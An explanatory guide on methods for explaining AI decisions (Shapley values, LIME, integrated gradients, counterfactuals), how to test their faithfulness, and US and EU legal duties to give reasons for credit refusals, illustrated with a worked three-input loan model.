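# Evaluating explanation methods and transparency tools for organisations that use AI

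## What explanation methods do and how they work

An explanation method is a procedure that produces a reason for an AI model's output. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to score people and cases. A model of the usual size combines its inputs in so many ways that nobody can work out the reason for one score by inspecting the model. Researchers have developed many explanation methods. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) counted 24 algorithms in a single family in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Different methods can give different answers about the same decision, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand.

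Suppose a lender uses a model with three yes/no inputs: missed payments (M), high debt (D) and a short credit history (H). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes the risk score 2M + 1.5D + 2DH, and the lender refuses the loan when the score is above 3. The last term is an interaction, so a short credit history adds 2 points only when the applicant also has high debt. An applicant for whom all three inputs are 1 gets a score of 5.5, is refused the loan and asks why.

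| What applies to the applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Approve |
| H | 0 | Approve |
| D | 1.5 | Approve |
| M | 2 | Approve |
| M and H | 2 | Approve |
| M and D | 3.5 | Refuse |
| D and H | 3.5 | Refuse |
| M, D and H | 5.5 | Refuse |

This example shows all of the model's workings, so anyone can check a method's answer against them. A real credit model has many more inputs and no formula that fits on one line.

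### Explaining a decision and documenting a system

The lender could tell the applicant how it built and governs the system, including which data it used, who approved the model and how staff check it for bias. It could also explain why this particular application failed. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the first kind of explanation "process-based" and the second "outcome-based". *What goes into an explanation?* uses this distinction throughout. It is a chapter of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, which has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Even an excellent process-based explanation could leave the applicant not knowing why the application failed. A "transparency tool" is any software, record or document that lets people see how an AI system works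 or why it acted, and explanation methods are one kind.

The field uses its terms inconsistently, so a buyer should not read much into a vendor's choice of words. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, explainability answers "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability answers "why". In a passage meant to clarify the terms, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) swaps these definitions.

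Some terms have more settled meanings. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reasons for a rejected loan application as an example of a local explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model that wasn't designed to be understood, whereas an interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. For example, a loan officer's explanation that "you were refused because you missed payments" is highly plausible but unfaithful, because without the missed payments the score would still be 3.5 and the lender would still refuse.

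Methods also differ in the access they need. Some require only the ability to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Others need the model's internals (its parameters or the intermediate values it computes), and a few need its training data. This matters because the organisation that uses an AI system (the deployer) is often not the one that supplies it (the provider), and a deployer may only be able to send queries.

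### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The Shapley value is the most widely used feature attribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or card transactions.

The idea comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up to work. Each employee's fair share is the rise in profit when they join those already present, averaged over every order in which the employees could have arrived. For a model, the inputs correspond to the employees and the score to the profit.

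Most models need a value in every field, though, so an input can't simply be left out. Instead, a stand-in value replaces the real one. These stand-in values are called the reference, or baseline. In the loan example, the reference is an applicant with none of the three problems and a score of 0. Choosing a different reference can change the explanation considerably.

For an input *i*, the Shapley value is

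$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the model's score when the inputs in *S* keep their real values and all the others take the reference values. The square bracket is the amount by which the score rises when *i* joins *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

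Three inputs can be switched on in six orders. Each row of the table shows one order, starting from the reference and switching on one input at a time.

| Order of arrival | Added by M | Added by D | Added by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, H | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| M, H, D | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| D, M, H | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D, H, M | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| H, M, D | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| H, D, M | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2.5** | **1** |

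So high debt receives 2.5 points, missed payments 2 and short history 1. These add up to 5.5, the full difference between the applicant's score and the reference. High debt and short history produce 2 of those points only when they occur together, and the averaging gives each one point.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made this approach popular under the name SHAP. It shows that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more (or the same) whatever the other inputs are.

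The result holds only once somebody has decided what it means for an input to be absent. *Absent* can mean one fixed reference, as here, or an average over values drawn from real data, with or without accounting for how the inputs are related. Two vendors can therefore both truthfully advertise "Shapley values" and report different numbers for the same applicant. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) takes its title from this problem, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions.

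The method takes the applicant's data, a reference and the ability to query the model, and returns one number per input. The basic version doesn't need access to the model's internals, although Chen and colleagues describe much faster versions that use the structure of particular model types. An exact calculation can be slow because it needs a score for every combination of inputs. There are eight combinations here, but over a billion for a model with 30 inputs, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

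### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply for cases close to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure. The software makes many altered copies of the case by switching off parts of it, sends each copy to the model and records the output. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the weighted results. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

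The loan example shows how this method handles an interaction. Suppose the method uses each of the eight combinations once and weights each copy by exp(−k/σ²), where *k* is the number of inputs that differ from the applicant's and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With σ equal to 1, the best-fitting linear model gives 2.96 for high debt, 2 for missed payments and 1.46 for short history. As the neighbourhood widens, these numbers move towards the Shapley values of 2.5, 2 and 1. As it narrows, they approach 3.5, 2 and 2, the amounts the score would lose if each input were removed alone. All of these settings are valid, but they describe the model over different ranges, and the user of a LIME chart rarely knows which range it covers.

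Lundberg and Lee proved that, with one particular choice of weights, LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values. They criticised LIME's original weights as a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee that the numbers add up to the model's output. At σ = 1, for example, the fitted line gives the applicant a score of about 5.36, while the model gives 5.5.

LIME only needs to query the model, and it works on text and images as well as tables. It can switch off words or patches of a picture even when the model works with less readable inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned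 a quirk of the dataset that was not visible in the accuracy figure, which is a good reason to run a method like this before deployment even if no customer sees the result.

They also acknowledged that no linear explanation will be faithful if the model is strongly curved even close to the case. The software can measure how badly the line fits the sampled copies and show that error alongside the explanation.

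### Gradient methods

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. Neural networks learn using gradients, so the tools for computing them come with the model, and computing the gradient for each input takes less computation than any other attribution method. The simplest version multiplies each gradient by the input's value.

Scoring an input by its gradient can fail badly where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

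Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference *r* to the actual input *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the stretch where the output rises, so the input gets its full credit of 1. As with Shapley values, the attributions always sum to the difference between the output and the output at the reference.

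A yes/no input can't change slightly, so gradients don't strictly apply to the loan model. But if we let M, D and H rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for M stays at 2, the gradient for D rises from 1.5 to 3.5 and averages 2.5, and the gradient for H rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. These averages equal the Shapley values. The two methods agree for formulas like this one, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If both inputs have a reference value of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

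They also argued that their method, integrated gradients, is the only one of its type that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies among methods of its type.

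Gradient methods take a case and a reference, and again return one number per input. They differ in that they need access to the model's internals and only work if the model's output changes smoothly. This rules out many of the tree-based models that lenders and fraud teams use, as well as any model that a deployer can only query. Gradient methods are quick for a neural network that the deployer controls. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough for one explanation.

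### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision, which may matter more to a refused applicant than how much each input contributed to the score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. It argues that such statements help people understand a decision, contest it and do better next time, without explaining the model's internal logic.

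To find a counterfactual, their software searches for altered data *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where *y′* is the output the person wants and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data *x*. The first term pushes the output towards the wanted value and the second keeps the change small. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough.

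A counterfactual explanation depends on how the method measures the size of a change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would make the network predict an average result. When they measured change by plain squared distance, the counterfactual for one student raised a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. When they instead measured each change against how much that input usually varies, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence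 that race played no part, because it describes only one of the ways to reach a different result.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use a definition that suits yes/no inputs better. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs such that resetting all of them changes the decision but resetting only some of them does not. In the loan example, resetting either missed payments or short history alone leaves a score of 3.5, which doesn't reverse the refusal. Resetting high debt alone does reverse it, because the score falls to 2, so high debt is one explanation. Missed payments and short history together are a second, because resetting both brings the score down to 1.5.

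In the Shapley values, by contrast, missed payments account for 2 of the 5.5 points, only slightly less than high debt. An applicant who reads the chart might reasonably start by clearing up the missed payments, but that alone would not change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a starker example with three yes/no inputs. The input with the largest Shapley value (10, against 6 for each of the others) could never affect the decision, because it raised the score only when the score had already passed the threshold. They argue that explaining a score is different from explaining a decision, and that feature attributions usually explain the score.

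One could compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. High debt then gets two thirds, and missed payments and short history get one sixth each, which is closer to the applicant's real situation. But the applicant still can't tell from these values which changes would reverse the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe two decision rules with identical Shapley values, even though changing either of two inputs reverses the decision under one rule and the other requires changing both.

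A counterfactual may describe a change in the data that a person can't make, such as acquiring a long credit history by next month. The search procedure of Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore accepts a penalty for changing each input, and an infinite penalty keeps an unchangeable input out of the answer. Their procedure only needs to query the model for scores. The version in Wachter and colleagues needs more access to the model because it uses the same gradient-based search that trains neural networks.

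### Similar past cases

A lender could also answer the applicant by pointing to earlier applicants whom the model treated similarly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits the idea to Caruana and colleagues in 1999 and compares it with doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. The software measures the distance from the new case to every case in the training data and returns the nearest few. A variant in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares the new case with a small set of typical examples, or prototypes, instead of individual neighbours.

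The difficulty is defining "near". Suppose the lender's files hold one past applicant with missed payments and high debt, whom it refused, and another with missed payments and a short history, whom it approved. Each differs from the new applicant in exactly one input, so they are equally similar by a simple count of differences, and showing both would be confusing. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, note that distances between raw inputs reflect the data more than the model. Researchers have therefore measured distance in the model's last internal layer, or between the feature attributions of the two cases. Comparing internal layers requires access to the model's internals, and every version requires the training data, which a deployer who bought the model may never see. Privacy is a further obstacle when the past cases are other people's loan applications.

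Even a well-chosen neighbouring example can mislead, because it shows only that the model treats two cases as alike, so the reader has to guess in what respect. Poché and colleagues describe a person who sees two objects that are both red and round and assumes the colour matters, when the model relies on the shape.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

For the same refusal, the applicant might be told that high debt contributed 2.5 points, that it contributed 2.96 points, or that the lender would have approved the loan without it. All three statements correctly describe something the model does. Which one is a good explanation depends on the test used to judge it, and researchers still classify these tests using a division that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

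The cheapest way to evaluate explanations involves no people. A researcher computes a score that stands in for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions or how far the output falls when the researcher removes the inputs it ranks highest. "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" calls this functionally-grounded evaluation and describes it as most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the thing measured matters.

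In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they use an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In the loan example, someone who knew only the numbers 2.5, 2 and 1 and added them up would predict the correct decision for all eight kinds of applicant, though only just, because without high debt the total is exactly 3. The same person would get the score wrong by one point in four of the eight cases, because addition can't express the interaction. Whether the explanation passes the test therefore depends on whether the experimenter asks for the decision or the score.

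Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. The lender would ask loan officers to review actual refusals, with and without explanations, and would count how many wrong refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded this as the strongest evidence, because it directly tests what the system is for, but acknowledged that it is also the hardest to collect. They add that the explanations one colleague would give another are an important standard of comparison.

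## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must get right

Before a lender can test its explanations, it has to decide who will read them and what the explanations will claim. An explanation might say, "If your debt had been low and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan." Anyone who can query the model can check this by changing that one input. A contract requirement that "the model must be explainable" is too vague for any test to show that a model has failed it.

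Asking for faithful explanations is more precise, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this requirement is incomplete until somebody decides what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine their results. Mathematics alone can't settle these choices, because they depend on who is using the explanation and why.

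### Four readers and their questions

An engineer fixing a model needs to know why it makes a certain kind of mistake. One explanation rarely shows this, so the engineer needs attributions for many cases, and often the training examples and the model's internals too. An explanation does the most harm here when it hides what the model relies on, because the engineer then repairs the wrong thing. In the loan example, an engineer who knows only the Shapley values of 2.5, 2 and 1 might drop short credit history from the model and expect scores to fall by about a point. Scores would instead fall by 2 points for applicants with both high debt and a short history, and stay the same for everyone else. The engineer therefore needs to see the interaction between debt and credit history, although it would only confuse most applicants.

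A loan officer reviewing a refusal must decide whether to overrule it. Seeing the few inputs that decided the case next to the documents in the file can help the officer notice, for example, that the applicant repaid a debt last month. The officer also benefits from knowing when the case is unlike those the model was trained on. The most harmful error here is a convincing reason for a wrong refusal, because it encourages over-reliance (accepting the model's output when it is wrong). Shanklin and colleagues describe the same danger for a clinician who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Only experiments can show whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes.

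The applicant wants to know why they got this decision, and usually also what they can check, change or dispute. A short list of reasons or a counterfactual explanation suits them best. The worst error is to leave out the input that decided the case. If that input was the applicant's debt, a notice that named only missed payments would lead them to fix the wrong problem. They would also have no reason to check the lender's record of the debt, even if it was wrong.

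An auditor or regulator needs to know whether the organisation's account of its system holds across all cases, and whether the model uses anything the law forbids. To reproduce an explanation, they need records of the model version, the applicant's data, the reference and the method's settings. Summaries of thousands of decisions are more useful to them than a well-written account of one. The main risk is that an innocent-looking reason conceals a forbidden one. Several explanations of the same refusal can all be correct, so a lender could pick whichever is hardest to contest. Auditors should choose the cases and rerun the method themselves rather than rely on examples the lender selected.

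### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender can either give its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. "You did not meet our internal standards" and "your score was too low" are not enough.

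The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation, contains the nearest thing in US law to a faithfulness requirement. The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", because it sounds odd. If an application goes through both a scoring model and human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, so the lender has to record which stage that was. A lender also can't simply pass on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision.

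In other respects the standard is low. The regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though according to the interpretation more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. "Level of debt" is also a lawful reason, even though it doesn't tell the applicant how much debt would have been acceptable.

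The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The two described methods suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. In the loan example, the lender would first have to decide how to divide the points that high debt and short history produce only in combination. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to divide them.

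In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), including two circulars about refusal notices. Circular 2022-03 had confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 had covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB also announced that it would reduce its own enforcement to what statute requires, and noted that state attorneys general and other federal agencies share much of its authority.

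A larger change followed in 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The CFPB published the final rule on April 22, and it took effect on July 21, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the government's audit office. The CFPB's summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of refusals among the topics covered. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left both the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination in place. Congress originally wanted these notices partly because lenders who must give their reasons are less likely to discriminate. With the effects test gone, it probably matters more whether the stated reason was the real one.

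The CFPB also issued a rule on May 1, 2026 that no longer requires small-business lenders to report their reasons for refusals, so outside auditors of those lenders have one fewer source of information.

### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars long disputed whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in February 2025.

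The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

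In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whom the company had scored had a genuine right to an explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, the intervals behind those values, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used.

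The judges added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had recommended eight years earlier, although the judges did not require it. In the CJEU's view, the right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

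The words "actually applied" matter most for testing. If the equal weighting had produced a good score and another calculation had produced the refusal, the company would have to explain that other calculation, and even an accurate explanation of the equal weighting would fail. However, the ruling sets no numerical standard of accuracy and does not discuss approximate methods such as LIME.

Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must hand the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A lender that buys its model should therefore make sure its contract obliges the provider to supply this information when a regulator asks.

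The duty can also fall on the company that calculates the score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The CJEU held in that case that credit scoring is itself an automated decision when another business "draws strongly" on the score to grant or refuse a contract. In the United States, by contrast, the lender must give the applicant the reasons for refusing credit, even when much of the relevant information came from a credit bureau.

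### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the ..." and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right covers most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and that decision significantly affects the person. It can therefore cover a loan refusal that an officer signed after reading a score, which might fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

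Many guides still give the old dates for these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The table follows the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Provider, to the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
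| Article 13, for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | Provider, to the deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Deployer, to the affected person | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text |

The amended timetable leaves unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, while the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, which keeps the Act's general starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right yet. A refused applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to.

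If the applicant's reading is correct, deployers must give explanations 16 months before providers must give deployers the information described in Article 13. A lender would be sensible to prepare now, especially since the GDPR already requires an explanation for fully automated refusals.

Article 86 is also vague about what an explanation must contain. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) acknowledges that it contains no detailed instructions on how to comply. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That would match the purpose the CJEU found in the GDPR, but no court has yet had to apply it to Article 86.

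### What supervisors and standards bodies expect

Financial supervisors use explanations to judge whether a bank understands and controls its models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has published a paper on how regulators can address explainability, summarised in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. BIS staff have started Project Noor to develop explanation tools for supervisors. Existing rules on model risk in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US cover explainability, explicitly or by implication, but only in very general terms.

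The paper rates several uses of AI on model complexity and the need for explanation. Credit underwriting is high on both, and fraud detection is medium to high on both. Summarising documents involves complex models but needs little explanation. Financial forecasting needs a lot, even though its models are simple. In these ratings, the need for explanation depends more on what the output is used for than on the model's complexity. Setting priorities by use therefore seems better than starting with the most opaque model.

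The same expectation applies when an organisation buys a model from someone else. Global Relay reports that in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms had "only a partial understanding" of the AI they used because it came from third parties.

The BIS paper also acknowledges that a full explanation may be impractical for a complex model. It suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided the bank adds safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and circuit breakers. This is reasonable for a bank's overall risk, but a refused applicant still needs a reason, and neither Regulation B nor the GDPR makes an exception for models that perform well.

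NIST set out a more general framework in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and the intended readers should be able to understand these explanations. The explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its outputs (faithfulness). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output, which NIST calls "knowledge limits". Explanation methods often neglect this last principle. LIME and Shapley values will produce a clear chart for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, even though the score itself may be worthless.

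The principles are voluntary and set no minimum standard. A lender that adopts them still has to decide who the explanations are for, how closely an explanation must match the model, and when a case is too unusual to score.

### A specification for the loan refusal

For the refused applicant in the loan example, the hardest of these decisions is choosing the reference. So far it has been someone with none of the three problems, which makes missed payments the second-largest reason. But many people without such a clean record get loans. The highest score the lender approves is 2, and two kinds of applicant have it: those with only missed payments, and those with missed payments and a short history.

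The refused applicant scores 3.5 points more than the first kind of approved applicant, and the Shapley values are 2.5 for high debt and 1 for short history. Compared with the second kind, high debt accounts for all 3.5 points. Missed payments have a value of 0 in both comparisons because the approved applicants had them too.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference like this, close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short. The CFPB accepts a comparison with either people who only just passed or all applicants, and the second could put missed payments back on the list. The lender should therefore write down its choice before it sees the results.

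| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Reader | The refused applicant, who knows nothing about credit scoring and may need to correct an error in the file |
| Claim | If the named inputs had their reference values and the rest of the application stayed the same, the lender would have approved the loan |
| Number of reasons | The smallest group that makes the claim true. If several inputs would each be enough alone, the notice names them all. If the claim needs more than four reasons, a loan officer reviews the case first |
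| Reference | Applicants with the highest approved score, which is 2 in this example. The claim must hold against each kind of applicant in this group |
| Permitted error | No notice names an input that the model did not use, or omits one that would have reversed the refusal alone. Repeating the calculation gives the same reasons for at least 99 of every 100 applicants |
| Deadline | In the US, 30 days after the completed application. In the EU, one month after a request under the GDPR, which the lender can extend by two months if the request is complex |
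| Resulting notice | "Your level of debt. If it had been low and nothing else had changed, we would have approved this loan." |

The claim is stricter than US law requires, since Regulation B would accept "level of debt" alone. The second sentence of the notice is worth adding because it is the part a test can prove false, and because it resembles the kind of statement the CJEU said a court could accept. The lender can check that sentence for every refusal by changing the named inputs and querying the model again, so there is no reason to tolerate errors in it. No law sets the figure of 99 in 100. It allows for methods that estimate their answers from a sample, and the lender should be ready to defend it to an auditor.

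A US lender still faces one legal risk, because a rule that selects the smallest group of reasons may omit a factor that the CFPB would consider a principal reason, which the official interpretation forbids. Before using the specification, the lender should take a sample of past refusals, choose reasons for them by one of the two methods in the interpretation, and have its lawyers examine every case in which those reasons differ from the ones the rule selects.

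## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Unlike in the loan example, there is no known correct answer to check an explanation of a real credit model against, because a lender that already knew what its model relied on wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing some inputs, querying the model again and checking whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

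There are many ways to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations, including tests of faithfulness, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. It found no agreed standard for choosing among them. The choice matters because two reasonable metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

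### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose the lender may name only one reason for the refusal. Let *s* be the model's score, *x* the applicant's data and *R* the set of inputs that the explanation names. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the data with the inputs in *R* reset to the reference, and $x^{R}$ for the data with everything except *R* reset. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

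Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the score depends on the named inputs, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency tests the claim that the named inputs are enough to produce the score by themselves, so a small drop is good. With an applicant who has none of the three problems as the reference, the results are:

| Single reason | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
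|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 2 | **3.5** | 1.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | **3.5** |
| Short history | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |

High debt scores highest of any single reason on comprehensiveness, but missed payments score highest on sufficiency. The rankings differ because high debt and a short credit history together produce 2 points, on top of the 1.5 points that debt produces by itself. Comprehensiveness is tested by resetting debt, which removes all 3.5 points. Sufficiency is tested by keeping debt and resetting the other features, including the short history, so only debt's own 1.5 points count.

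Without the interaction, missed payments would rank first on both metrics. The two metrics give the same ranking in any model that only adds up separate contributions, so a conflict between them is a sign that inputs interact.

One response is to require both properties. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which concerns models that process networks of connected items, scores faithfulness as the harmonic mean of a sufficiency measure and a necessity measure, which is low whenever either measure is low. In the loan example, resetting debt removes 64% of the 5.5 points and debt alone keeps 27% of them, while both figures are 36% for missed payments. Debt therefore scores slightly higher, at 0.38 against 0.36. But a lender that judged each reason by the worse of its two results would choose missed payments, so the ranking still depends on how the metrics are combined.

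### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

A feature attribution contains numbers, so a metric can test the numbers as well as the names. Infidelity treats them as predictions of how far the score will fall when the inputs change:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *φ* is the list of attributions, *I* is a change to the inputs and *μ* is the distribution from which the tester draws changes. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the predicted fall and the square bracket is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error, so lower is better.

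Faithfulness correlation makes a weaker demand. The tester resets random groups *S* of a fixed size and calculates

$$\text{Corr}_{S}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Bigr)$$

The claim is now only that groups with larger attributions produce larger falls. Doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged but would usually change the infidelity.

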